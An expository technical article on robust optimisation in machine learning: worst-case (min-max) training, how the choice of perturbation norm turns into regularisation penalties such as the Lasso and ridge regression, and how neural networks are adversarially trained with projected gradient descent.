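# Robust optimisation of machine-learning models: how the result depends on the robustness metric and on model complexity

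## Worst-case training: the problem and its vocabulary

Robust optimisation is a branch of mathematical optimisation for problems with uncertain data. The modeller specifies the set of values the data might take, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the solution whose worst result over that set is as good as possible. The method doesn't require probabilities for these values. In machine learning, the uncertain data are the inputs to a model, such as the pixels of a photograph, and the solution is the model's parameters. Most of the work concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into classes. For classifiers, the uncertainty set, also called the perturbation set, contains the small changes an opponent might make to an input to cause a wrong answer. Fitting a model to inputs altered in this way is called adversarial training.

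An experiment in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* shows why worst-case training is needed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel grey images of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.2% of unseen digits correctly. They then shifted each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, choosing the direction of each shift to raise the network's error. Accuracy fell to 6.4%, worse than random guessing among ten digits. On colour photographs, much smaller shifts are enough to cause errors, and they are often too faint for a person to notice.

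### From average loss to worst-case loss

Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here x is an input, a list of d numbers, and y is its correct label. D is the distribution that the pairs (x, y) come from, and 𝔼 is the average over D. In practice, a finite set of training examples stands in for D. The model's parameters, or weights, are θ, and the loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. A model can bring the average loss close to zero and still give wrong answers at points very close to nearly every example, because those points almost never occur under D and so add almost nothing to the average.

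The robust version puts a second optimisation inside the first:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here δ is a perturbation, a list of d numbers added to the input, and S is the set of perturbations the opponent may use. The label y stays fixed. This is a substantive assumption, because it requires S to contain only perturbations that do not change the correct answer.

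The minimisation is outside the maximisation, so the trainer fixes θ first, and the opponent then sees θ and picks the most damaging δ. Because the maximum is inside the average, the opponent picks a new δ for each example. Reversing the order would help the trainer, who could then tune the model to known perturbations. Wald (1950) gave an extreme example in *Statistical Decision Functions*. Two players each name a positive integer, and the player with the larger number wins a point from the other. Whoever has to commit first loses, so the value of the game changes from −1 to +1 with the order of play. The order makes no difference in some games, but the standard theorems that prove this do not cover neural networks, whose loss is neither convex in θ nor concave in δ. A defence that works only against perturbations fixed in advance is therefore not robust in the formula's sense.

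If the inner maximum is small enough at an example, no perturbation in S can fool the model there, though one outside S still might. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the average is still taken over unaltered examples, so the model has to be stable only around typical data, not across the whole space of possible inputs.

### Measuring the size of a change

The usual choice of S is every perturbation whose size is at most ε. The number ε is the radius, and a norm measures the size. Four measures dominate the literature:

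- ℓ0 counts the entries that change. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling a perturbation does not double the count.)
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single entry.

An image of four grey pixels is enough to show how they differ.

| Change to the four pixels | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
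|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The strong change to one pixel and the faint change to all four have the same ℓ1 size. The faint change is half as large as the strong one in ℓ2, a quarter as large in ℓ∞, and four times as large in ℓ0.

On a full-sized picture, a tight ℓ0 limit allows a few specks of any brightness but no change elsewhere, whereas a tight ℓ∞ limit allows a faint grain over the whole picture but no visible speck. Limits in ℓ1 and ℓ2 allow either, since the opponent can concentrate the change in one place or spread it out. Spreading uses up less of an ℓ2 limit, because squaring makes one large change count for more than many small ones with the same total.

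A perturbation radius is meaningful only when the norm is specified. For example, a colour image in the CIFAR-10 photograph collection has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, giving 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. A common ℓ∞ radius for such images is 8/255, or about 0.031. If the opponent shifts every entry by that amount, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74, and an ℓ1 norm of about 96. That is more than three times too long to fit in an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, yet the same ball allows a change of 0.5 to a single entry, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

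So neither set contains the other, and neither radius is stricter. Enlarging the ℓ2 ball to a radius of 1.74 would make it cover the whole ℓ∞ set, but would also let three entries change from 0 to 1. The mismatch grows with the square root of the number of entries, so it is worse for larger images.

A radius can also be so large that we can no longer assume the right answer survives the change. Mądry and colleagues note that an opponent who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover the label.

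### Threat model, robust accuracy and capacity

A threat model specifies what an adversary may change, by how much, and what the adversary knows about the model. The norm and radius cover only part of this. Zhao distinguishes an adversary who alters inputs after training from one who corrupts the training data, and warns that a defence against either may do nothing against the other. The min-max objective above addresses only the first kind of adversary.

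Accuracy under attack also depends on what the attacker knows about the model. The inner maximum assumes an attacker who knows θ exactly. Mądry and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network with a seven-step attack at radius 8/255. The network classified 50.0% of test images correctly when the attack used the network's own gradients, and 64.2% when the attack computed its perturbations on a separately trained copy. The perturbation set was the same in both tests, so the fourteen-point difference comes from the attacker's knowledge of the network.

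Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest perturbation found within the set. Finding the true worst case is generally intractable for a neural network, so researchers search for a bad perturbation and report the model's accuracy under the one they find. The CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on unaltered images. Against searches of the same perturbation set, it scored 56.1% with one step, 50.0% with seven and 45.8% with twenty. A figure from a search is thus an upper limit on the real robust accuracy, and a better search may lower it. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated norm and radius changes a given prediction, so certificates can provide a lower limit.

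Capacity, or model complexity, is how rich a family of functions a model can represent. Researchers usually approximate it by the network's width, depth or number of parameters, though two networks with equal counts can differ in what they represent. Suppose a straight line separates two classes of points in the plane. The perturbed inputs around each point form a square under ℓ∞ and a disc under ℓ2. The line may cut through some of the squares, and a boundary that avoids them all may have to bend a good deal. Avoiding the discs may require a different boundary. The capacity a robust model needs therefore depends partly on the perturbation set S. According to Mądry and colleagues, once S is fixed, the lowest worst-case loss that training could reach depends entirely on the architecture.

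### What a robustness figure refers to

Any published figure depends on three choices that are easily confused: the perturbation set used in training, the perturbation set used in testing, and the score reported. The first affects the model's parameters, and the second determines which perturbations the model is tested against. The score may be accuracy on unaltered inputs, accuracy under a particular attack, or a proved lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and these can differ widely for the same model.

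The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 0.3 shows how much measured robustness can vary with the perturbations used to test it. The network scored 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% under their strongest attack at the training radius. It did as well or better at smaller ℓ∞ radii, but its accuracy dropped sharply shortly beyond 0.3. They also tested it with ℓ2 perturbations, which it had not been trained against, and reported quite good accuracy even at a length of 4.5, but later attacks overturned that result.

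A weak search for the worst perturbation can overstate robustness even when the perturbation set is clearly stated. Mądry and colleagues say that *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.7, and object that this radius allows any image to be changed to uniform grey. The 70% was the accuracy under one quick attack and could not have been the accuracy under the worst perturbation in the set.

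### From Wald's games to neural networks

Wald outlined the worst-case principle in papers of 1939 and 1945 and set it out in full in his 1950 book. A statistician must choose a decision rule without knowing the true distribution of the data. One option is to assume prior probabilities for the candidate distributions and minimise the average risk, but Wald observed that such probabilities often do not exist or are unknown. The minimax rule instead minimises the largest risk over all the candidates. Wald presented this as a game against Nature. He conceded that Nature can hardly be said to want the statistician to fail, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. A classifier under attack, however, may face a real opponent with exactly that aim.

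Soyster (1973) introduced the idea to mathematical programming in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*. Soyster replaced the fixed columns of numbers in a linear problem with convex sets and defined an acceptable solution by set containment. This guards against every coefficient being wrong at once, so the solutions are very cautious. Few researchers followed up this work. When they wrote *Robust Convex Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) knew of only two papers that had.

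Their own paper gave the field much of its present form. They defined a robust counterpart for each uncertain problem, an ordinary optimisation problem in which every constraint must hold for all data in the uncertainty set, and showed that ellipsoidal sets often keep this counterpart solvable. Their example is a cantilever arm built from thin bars. The optimal design for the intended load had a compliance (a measure of how far it gives way) of 1, but this rose above 3,000 under a badly placed force only a tenth as large. The robust design had a compliance of 1.0024 under the intended load and at most 1.003 under any small stray force.

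Protection here worsened the optimal value by a quarter of one per cent. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski explain that engineering problems often have a large region of nearly optimal solutions. Ordinary optimisation tends to stop at the edge of that region, where a slight change in the data can ruin the solution, while the robust counterpart picks a point well inside. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) found that robust solutions to 90 standard linear programs were also almost optimal. The loss has been larger for neural networks. The CIFAR-10 architecture of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images with ordinary training and 87.3% with robust training.

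It was also clear before anyone applied robust optimisation to deep learning that the answer depends on the uncertainty set. In *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) divided an investor's money among ten assets using 300 months of past returns, and compared three uncertainty sets with an exact probabilistic solution. An ellipsoid around the average returns and a set built from averages over subsets of the months both came close to the exact solution on the historical data. A set that capped the total shortfall across assets gave more cautious portfolios. They then changed the returns at random by up to 2%. The cautious portfolios barely changed, while those from the other two sets performed substantially worse, and at least one robust method now beat the exact solution at every return level tested.

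Shaham and colleagues brought this framework to neural networks in 2015. They gave each training example its own uncertainty set, typically a ball around the input in some norm, and showed that existing methods of training on altered examples approximately solved the resulting min-max problem. Two years later Mądry and colleagues, who traced the formulation back to Wald, replaced the single step used to find each perturbation with a multi-step search. Their work made the objective the standard starting point, and it still is. Zhao, writing in July 2026, defines robust risk by the same formula and treats the norm and radius as part of the modelling assumptions.

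## How the shape of the uncertainty set becomes a penalty on the model

When a model is linear in the uncertain quantities, the inner maximisation can be solved exactly. The worst case equals the ordinary value plus a penalty, which is a norm of the model's weights. The shape of the uncertainty set determines which norm. Statisticians already add such penalties to their models for other reasons, so some familiar methods are also worst-case methods.

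### The dual norm

Let w be a list of weights and δ a perturbation of size at most ε. The perturbation changes a linear score by w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …. The opponent chooses δ to make this sum as large as possible.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the opponent can move every entry by up to ε and gains most by moving each one the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The gain is then ε times the ℓ1 norm of w, which is the sum of the absolute weights. Under an ℓ1 limit, the sizes of all the moves can add up to at most ε. Moving an entry by one unit gains at most the absolute value of its weight, so the opponent does best to move only the entry with the largest absolute weight, for a gain of ε times the ℓ∞ norm of w. Under an ℓ2 limit, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the gain is at most ε times the ℓ2 norm of w, and a perturbation of length ε in the direction of w achieves this.

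One identity covers all three cases:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\,\|w\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The norm on the right is the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. Hölder's inequality bounds w·δ above by ‖w‖_q times ‖δ‖_p. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the opponent reaches this bound by giving each entry of δ the sign of its weight and a size proportional to the absolute weight raised to the power q − 1. With weights of 3 and −4, the largest value of w·δ is 7ε under ℓ∞, 5ε under ℓ2 and 4ε under ℓ1.

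An ℓ∞ adversary can exploit every weight, however small, so protecting against it requires keeping the sum of the weights' absolute values small. An ℓ1 adversary gains only from the weight with the largest absolute value, so protecting against it requires that no single weight be large in absolute value.

### Safety margins for an uncertain constraint

The same reasoning gives the safety margin for a linear constraint with uncertain coefficients. Suppose a van has a weight limit b. The planner loads an amount xᵢ of item i, whose weight per unit is aᵢ, so the load must satisfy a·x ≤ b. The planner knows only an estimate āᵢ of each weight and the largest possible error âᵢ. The true weight is then āᵢ + âᵢzᵢ for some unknown zᵢ between −1 and 1. If the constraint must hold for every z in a set Z, it becomes

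$$\bar a\cdot x+\max_{z\in Z}\sum_i z_i\,\hat a_i x_i\;\le\; b$$

The second term is the spare capacity that the planner must leave as a safety margin. The largest error that item i can contribute to the load is eᵢ = âᵢ|xᵢ|. The margin is a measure of the size of the list e of these errors, and three choices of Z give three different measures.

Soyster's set is a box, in which every zᵢ may take its extreme value at the same time. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's set is an ellipsoid, which limits the ℓ2 norm of z to a radius ρ. Bertsimas and Sim's budgeted set keeps each zᵢ between −1 and 1 and limits the sum of their absolute values to a budget Γ. If Γ is a whole number, the worst case in the budgeted set has Γ items at their extreme values and the rest at their estimated values.

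Take 100 parcels, each loaded once (so every xᵢ is 1), with weights known to within 0.1 kg. Every eᵢ is then 0.1.

| Uncertainty set | Safety margin | Margin for the 100 parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Sum of all the eᵢ (ℓ1 norm of e) | 100 × 0.1 = 10 kg |
| Ellipsoid, ρ = 3 | ρ times the ℓ2 norm of e | 3 × √(100 × 0.01) = 3 kg |
| Budget, Γ = 20 | Sum of the 20 largest eᵢ | 20 × 0.1 = 2 kg |

A ball of radius 3 would let a single zᵢ reach 3, although its true value cannot exceed 1. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski therefore intersect the ellipsoid with the box. This doesn't change the margin for the parcels, since the worst point in the ball has every zᵢ equal to 0.3, but it matters when the uncertainty is concentrated. Suppose one crate has a possible error of 4 kg and 60 parcels have errors of up to 0.1 kg each. The total possible error is still 10 kg, so the box margin stays the same, but the margin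 for the ellipsoid within the box rises to about 6.2 kg and the budgeted margin to 5.9 kg.

### How often the constraint fails

The box margin can never fail as long as the errors stay within their limits. The other two margins can still fail, with a probability that depends on the distribution of the errors. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's set keeps the probability of an overload to at most exp(−ρ²/2). Under the same assumptions, a simple bound for the budgeted set is exp(−Γ²/2n), where n is the number of uncertain coefficients. For the parcels, these bounds are 1.1% for the ellipsoid and 13.5% for the budget of 20. A budget of 30 would give the same bound and the same 3 kg margin as the ellipsoid.

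Both bounds are cautious. If each parcel is equally likely to be 0.1 kg too heavy or 0.1 kg too light, the total error exceeds 2 kg about 1.8% of the time and 3 kg about 0.09% of the time.

In this coin-flip case, every zᵢ is either 1 or −1, so the ℓ2 norm of z is always 10. The true weights never lie inside the ball of radius 3, but the load still stays within the limit more than 99.9% of the time. The ball is used to calculate a margin and does not need to contain the data.

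*Probabilistic Guarantees in Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet, 2021) derives both bounds from ρ(Z), the shortest distance from the centre of the uncertainty set Z to its boundary. For independent errors with light tails, the probability of violation is at most exp(−ρ(Z)²/2). A ball of radius ρ extends equally far in all directions. An ℓ1 limit of Γ extends only Γ/√n in its thinnest direction, where all the coefficients count equally, and the parcels lie in exactly this direction. The calculation can omit the box limits because the real errors stay within them anyway. To keep the risk below 1%, the ball needs a radius of about 3.03 however many coefficients there are, while the budget Γ has to grow with √n, to about 30 for 100 coefficients or 303 for 10,000.

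They also give the bound exp(−s²/2v²), which uses the finished solution. Here s is the spare capacity and v is the ℓ2 norm of e. Suppose the planner uses a budget of 20, loads only 40 of the 100 parcels and leaves exactly the required 2 kg spare. The bound for this load is 0.7%, compared with 13.5% for the bound fixed in advance.

These probabilities depend heavily on the errors being independent. If a faulty scale makes every parcel 0.1 kg heavier or lighter than estimated, all in the same direction, the van is 10 kg over its estimated weight half the time, and a 3 kg margin is too small. Without independence, the general bound weakens to exp(−ρ(Z)²/2n), which is 96% for the ball of radius 3. An opponent who chooses the errors is the extreme case of dependence, because all the errors then push in the same direction, so these probabilities give no assurance about a classifier under attack.

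### The price of robustness

A larger margin lowers the best value the planner can achieve. Bertsimas and Sim called this loss the price of robustness and measured it on a knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable selection of items within a weight limit. There were 200 items, and each weight could differ from its estimate by up to 10%. With no protection, the best selection was worth 5,592. Full protection, which assumes every weight is at its worst, reduced this to 5,283, a loss of 5.5%. A budget of 36.8 gave 5,506, a loss of 1.5%, and kept the probability of exceeding the limit to at most 0.57%. The 0.57% comes from a sharper bound than the exponential one, which gives 3.4% at the same budget.

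Full protection therefore sacrificed performance mostly to guard against an event that independent errors would almost never produce. The budget would recover less of that performance if the problem had fewer items or the errors moved together.

The choice of set also affects how long the problem takes to solve. The box and the budgeted set keep a linear problem linear, and the ellipsoid turns it into a second-order cone problem, which is still fast to solve. Problems with exact probabilistic constraints can take far longer. Bertsimas and colleagues, in the portfolio comparison from their 2010 survey, solved 600 robust problems in just under ten minutes, while eight problems with exact constraints took about 5.2 hours.

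### Regression with errors in the features

In linear regression, the modeller chooses the weights, so the extra term becomes part of the fitting criterion. Let X be a table with one row for each of m examples and one column per feature, and let y be the list of numbers to predict. Least squares finds the weights β that make the residual, y − Xβ, as short as possible. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the ℓ2 norm of β, which shrinks the weights towards zero. The Lasso instead penalises the ℓ1 norm, which tends to set many of them to exactly zero. Both penalties are usually used to stop the model from fitting chance patterns in the data.

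Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, showed that the Lasso also solves a worst-case problem. Suppose the recorded values of each feature may be wrong, and that the errors in each column of X form a list with an ℓ2 norm of at most λ. Call these error lists δ₁, δ₂ and so on, and the whole table of errors Δ. For fixed coefficients, the errors change the residual from r to r − Σβᵢδᵢ. By the triangle inequality, the new length cannot exceed the length of r plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. The opponent can reach that limit by lining up every column's errors with the residual, with signs chosen so that each one makes it longer. The bound is therefore exact:

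$$\min_\beta\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\lambda\ \forall i}\|y-(X+\Delta)\beta\|_2=\min_\beta\;\|y-X\beta\|_2+\lambda\|\beta\|_1$$

The right-hand side is the Lasso with the length of the residual instead of the squared length. The squared version has the same solutions at different values of λ, so λ equals the size of the error only in the unsquared form. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (Lu, 2026) includes the result.

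The equivalence helps in choosing the penalty. An engineer who knows that one sensor is accurate and another is noisy can set a different error limit for each sensor's column. The penalty on each coefficient is then proportional to the error allowed in its feature.

The penalty depends on how the columns share the error. The opponent gains Σcᵢ|βᵢ| by giving column i an error of length cᵢ. By the central identity, with the error lengths c in place of δ, a limit on some norm of c produces a penalty in the dual norm of β. Limiting each column's error separately puts an ℓ∞ limit on c and gives the ℓ1 penalty. Limiting the Frobenius norm of the errors (the square root of the sum of all the squared errors in the table) puts an ℓ2 limit on c and gives a penalty of λ times the ℓ2 norm of β, a form of ridge regression.

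The ℓ1 penalty discourages small coefficients much more than the ℓ2 penalty does. Take a model with a single coefficient of 1, and add a second feature with a coefficient of 0.01. The ℓ1 norm rises from 1 to 1.01, but the ℓ2 norm rises only to 1.00005. Under separate column limits, the new feature has to reduce the norm of the residual by at least 0.01λ to be worth including, which is 200 times as much as under the shared limit. Xu and colleagues explain that the Lasso drops a feature if some error the uncertainty set permits in its column would make the feature irrelevant to the prediction.

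The elastic net's combined penalty, λ‖β‖₁ + μ‖β‖₂, corresponds to an opponent who adds two tables of errors to X, one with every column's length limited to λ and one with a Frobenius norm of at most μ. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization in linear and matrix regression* (Bertsimas and Copenhaver, 2014) describes this combination, but its formula mistakenly limits each entry of the first table to λ instead of each column's length. The paper shows elsewhere that entry-by-entry limits do not give the ℓ1 penalty.

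The word "robust" has other meanings in statistics. *The Trimmed Lasso* (2017) contrasts the min-max problem with methods that minimise over both the model and the errors in the data. Total least squares, for example, looks for the small correction to the data that gives the best fit, on the assumption that errors have made a good relationship look worse. It can't protect against an opponent, because it assumes the most helpful error, while robust optimisation assumes the most harmful one. Algorithmic stability, another meaning, measures how much a fitted model changes when one training example is removed. Xu and colleagues prove that a method that produces sparse solutions cannot be stable, so the Lasso is sensitive to the loss of a single example even though it is robust to bounded errors in its features.

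### When the worst case is not a penalty

The derivation assumed that the opponent could align the errors with the residual at full strength. Many uncertainty sets don't allow this, including the most natural one for digital data, in which each entry of the table may change by at most λ.

With such a set, the opponent can shift the prediction for each example by up to t = λ‖β‖₁, and so increases the size of every component of the residual by t. How much this adds to the residual's overall length depends on the residual. Suppose there are 100 examples, t = 0.1, and the residual has length 1 before the attack. If the residual is 0.1 on every example, the attack doubles each component and the length rises to 2. If it is 1 on one example and zero on the rest, the length rises to √(1.1² + 99 × 0.1²), or about 1.48. The coefficients have the same norm in both cases, but the attack adds 1 to the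 length in the first and about 0.48 in the second, so no penalty that depends on β alone can reproduce its effect.

Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that the worst case for this set lies between the objectives of two Lasso problems, with penalties λ‖β‖₁ and √m λ‖β‖₁. With 10,000 examples, the two penalties differ by a factor of 100, so knowing the size of the errors does little to narrow down the right penalty strength. They also prove that the robust problem and the penalised problem may have no solution in common, whatever the strength of the penalty. Tuning a standard penalty may therefore never produce the robust solution for a particular uncertainty set.

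The equivalence depends on the loss as well as the uncertainty set. Suppose each example, a row of X, has its own perturbation with an ℓ_q norm of at most λ. This is the closest regression analogue of an attack on images. If the loss is the sum of the absolute errors, the worst case is exactly the ordinary loss plus mλ times the dual norm of β. If the loss is the ℓ2 norm of the residual, no penalty on β gives the worst case exactly.

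| Limit on the errors | Loss | Worst case adds |
|---|---|---|
| λ on each column's ℓ2 length | Length of residual | λ‖β‖₁ (Lasso) |
| λ on the Frobenius norm of the table | Length of residual | λ‖β‖₂ (ridge) |
| λ on each row's ℓ_q norm | Sum of absolute errors | mλ times the dual norm of β |
| λ on each entry | Length of residual | An amount that depends on the residual |

### Classifiers and the complexity of the model

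In its basic form, a support vector machine classifies an example x as +1 or −1 by the sign of the score w·x + b. The usual loss for an example with label y is the hinge loss, max(1 − y(w·x + b), 0), which is zero when the score has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. The standard method adds a penalty c‖w‖ to the total loss.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that this penalty also comes from an uncertainty set. The opponent has a total allowance c, which it may divide among the training examples in any way. The norm on the perturbations is the dual of the norm in the penalty. If no straight boundary separates the classes, every classifier gets at least one example wrong, and the opponent can raise that example's loss by exactly c‖w‖ by using the whole allowance on it. Dividing the allowance gains no more, because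 each unit of perturbation raises an example's loss by at most ‖w‖. If the classes are separable, part of the perturbation may move an example towards the boundary without raising its loss, so the penalty is only an upper limit on the total increase in loss.

Adversarial training gives the opponent much more, since every example has its own full allowance ε. The central identity gives the worst-case loss at one example:

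$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\max\big(1-y(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b),\,0\big)=\max\big(1-y(w\cdot x+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_q,\,0\big)$$

The dual norm is now inside the hinge, so its effect differs between examples. Suppose ε‖w‖_q is 0.2. An example with a score of 3 on the correct side has zero loss before and after the attack. At a score of 1.1, the loss rises from 0 to 0.1, and at 0.5 it rises from 0.5 to 0.7. For the same weights, a penalty outside the hinge would add the same amount to the loss however far the examples were from the boundary.

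Separate allowances also make the solution more cautious. Xu and colleagues point out that the smallest set with separate allowances that contains their shared set allows a total perturbation of mc over m examples, instead of c. They use this to explain why earlier work found that ordinary regularised classifiers often do better than classifiers built for separate allowances when the disturbance is neutral noise. But if an opponent can alter every input, separate allowances describe the threat correctly, and a shared allowance would understate it.

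The usual explanation for why a penalty on w works is that it limits the complexity of the model, since small weights rule out many functions the model could otherwise represent. Xu and colleagues instead explain its success by treating the test examples as perturbed copies of the training examples. A classifier whose error rises little under perturbation will then have similar errors on both. Their bound on the test error doesn't depend on how complex the family of classifiers is.

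For linear models, the same penalty term provides robustness and limits complexity, so a modeller who chooses a perturbation norm also chooses how to measure complexity. Perturbations bounded in the ℓ∞ norm lead to a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, and those bounded in the ℓ2 norm lead to a penalty on the Euclidean length of the weight vector. The connection is looser for neural networks because they respond nonlinearly to perturbations, and their training algorithms can favour small weights in some norm even when the objective contains no penalty. When Shaham and colleagues applied robust optimisation to neural networks, they cited the results on the Lasso, ridge regression and support vector machines as precedents, but their training method had to search for each perturbation.

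Xu and colleagues also suggest a way to choose the norm when the disturbance is noise of unknown form. The modeller splits the training examples into two equal groups, treats one as a disturbed copy of the other, and examines the direction and size of the differences. If some features vary much more than others, the uncertainty set should be an ellipsoid stretched along those features, and the penalty should not treat all the weights alike.

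### Two rules and three norms

A small classification problem shows how the norm can reverse a comparison between models. An input has one strong feature with the value 1 and 100 weak features with the value 0.2 each, and its correct class is positive. Rule A predicts "positive" if the strong feature is above zero. Rule B predicts "positive" if the sum of the weak features is above zero. Both rules classify this input correctly.

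We can compare the two rules' robustness by the size of the smallest perturbation that brings each rule's score down to zero. By the central identity, this size is the score divided by the dual norm of the weights. Rule A has a score of 1 and a single weight of 1, so the size is 1 in every norm. Rule B has a score of 20 and 100 weights of 1, whose ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are 100, 10 and 1.

| Perturbation norm | Rule A | Rule B | More robust rule |
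|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 20/100 = 0.2 | A, by a factor of 5 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 20/10 = 2 | B, by a factor of 2 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 20/1 = 20 | B, by a factor of 20 |

An ℓ∞ opponent can lower all 100 weak features by 0.2 at the same time, which reduces rule B's score to zero, while the same change leaves the strong feature at 0.8. For an ℓ1 opponent, the changes to each feature add up, so cancelling the weak features takes a total change of 20, while cancelling the strong one takes only 1.

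At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, rule A resists every permitted perturbation and rule B doesn't. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, the reverse is true. Tests in the two norms would therefore rank these models in opposite orders, and both rankings would be correct.

Rules that combine all 101 features can do a little better than either, but the best combination also depends on the norm. Among linear rules with no constant term, the greatest distance to the boundary equals the norm of the input. Under ℓ∞ this distance is 1, and rule A achieves it by ignoring the weak features. Under ℓ2 it is √5 (about 2.24), and the best rule weights each feature in proportion to its value. Under ℓ1 it is 21, and the best rule gives every feature the same weight. The ℓ∞ solution has a single non-zero weight for the same reason that the Lasso drops features. In both problems the penalty is the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which is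 the dual of ℓ∞, so even a small weight adds its full size to the penalty.

The disagreement grows with the number of features. With 10,000 features of value 0.02 in place of the 100 weak features, Rule B's distance to the boundary is still 2 in ℓ2, but it falls to 0.02 in ℓ∞ and rises to 200 in ℓ1. In this example, a modeller who knows the threat can choose the right rule. Later theorems show that for some data, however, no classifier does well in both norms.

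## How neural networks are trained against worst-case perturbations

A formula gives the worst perturbation for a linear model, but the trainer of a neural network has to search for it. Most networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proves that finding the worst perturbation for such a network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The trainer therefore looks for a damaging perturbation of each example and adjusts the weights as if it were the worst one.

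### One step of training

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The search climbs the loss, and the name comes from treating this as descent on the negative loss. One training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. For each example x, pick a random starting perturbation δ inside the set S.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ, move δ a short way in the direction that raises the loss, and project it back into S if it has left. Repeat this a fixed number of times.
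4. Hold δ fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at x + δ, average it over the batch, and move the weights against it.

The next step uses new examples and new perturbations, because the weights have changed. Each search starts at a random point because, as the online tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains, if every search began at the unaltered input, the network could learn a loss surface that is nearly flat at exactly that point and steep just beside it. According to Mądry and colleagues, one start per example is enough in training, since each example gets a new start every time it comes up.

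The search for worst-case perturbations takes up most of the computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training iteration with ten PGD steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### Where the norm enters

The norm affects both the direction of each move in the search and the projection. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and α the step size. Over a short distance the loss is nearly linear, so the dual-norm calculation, with g in place of the weights w, gives the move of size α that increases the loss most.

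| | ℓ∞ set | ℓ2 set |
|---|---|---|
| Move | δ + α · sign(g) | δ + α · g/‖g‖₂ |
| Projection | Cut each entry back to between −ε and ε | If δ is longer than ε, shrink it to length ε |
| Example: after the move | (0.13, −0.05) | (0.11, −0.04) |
| Example: after the projection | (0.10, −0.05) | (0.094, −0.034) |

The example has two pixels, a starting perturbation of (0.08, 0), a gradient of (3, −4), a step size of 0.05 and a radius of 0.1. The ℓ∞ step changes both pixels by the same amount, although their gradients differ, and the projection alters only the pixel whose perturbation exceeded the radius. The ℓ2 step changes the second pixel more than the first, and the projection shrinks both pixels' perturbations.

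On a real image, the ℓ∞ search shifts almost every pixel by a similar amount, while the ℓ2 search puts most of the change where the gradient is large. Two networks trained on the same photographs with different norms therefore learn from different altered versions of them.

### What Danskin's theorem justifies

Step 4 treats δ as a constant, although changing the weights also changes which δ is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut under certain conditions. Let L(θ, x + δ, y) be the loss at one example, and let φ(θ) be its maximum over S. Suppose that S is closed and bounded, and that the gradient of the loss with respect to θ exists everywhere and varies continuously with both θ and δ. If the weights move in a direction h, the maximum then changes at the rate

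$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

where S*(θ) contains every perturbation that attains the maximum. If there is only one, δ*, then the gradient of φ is simply the gradient of the loss at x + δ*. The trainer can find the worst perturbation, forget how it was found, and differentiate as usual.

Neural networks trained with PGD don't meet these conditions. ReLU units put kinks in the loss, where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks have zero volume, so training should almost never land on one. The search may also stop at a local maximum instead of the worst perturbation in S. In that case, they argue, the theorem still applies to a smaller set in which the perturbation found is the worst. The update then lowers the worst-case loss over that smaller set, but the loss elsewhere in S may rise.

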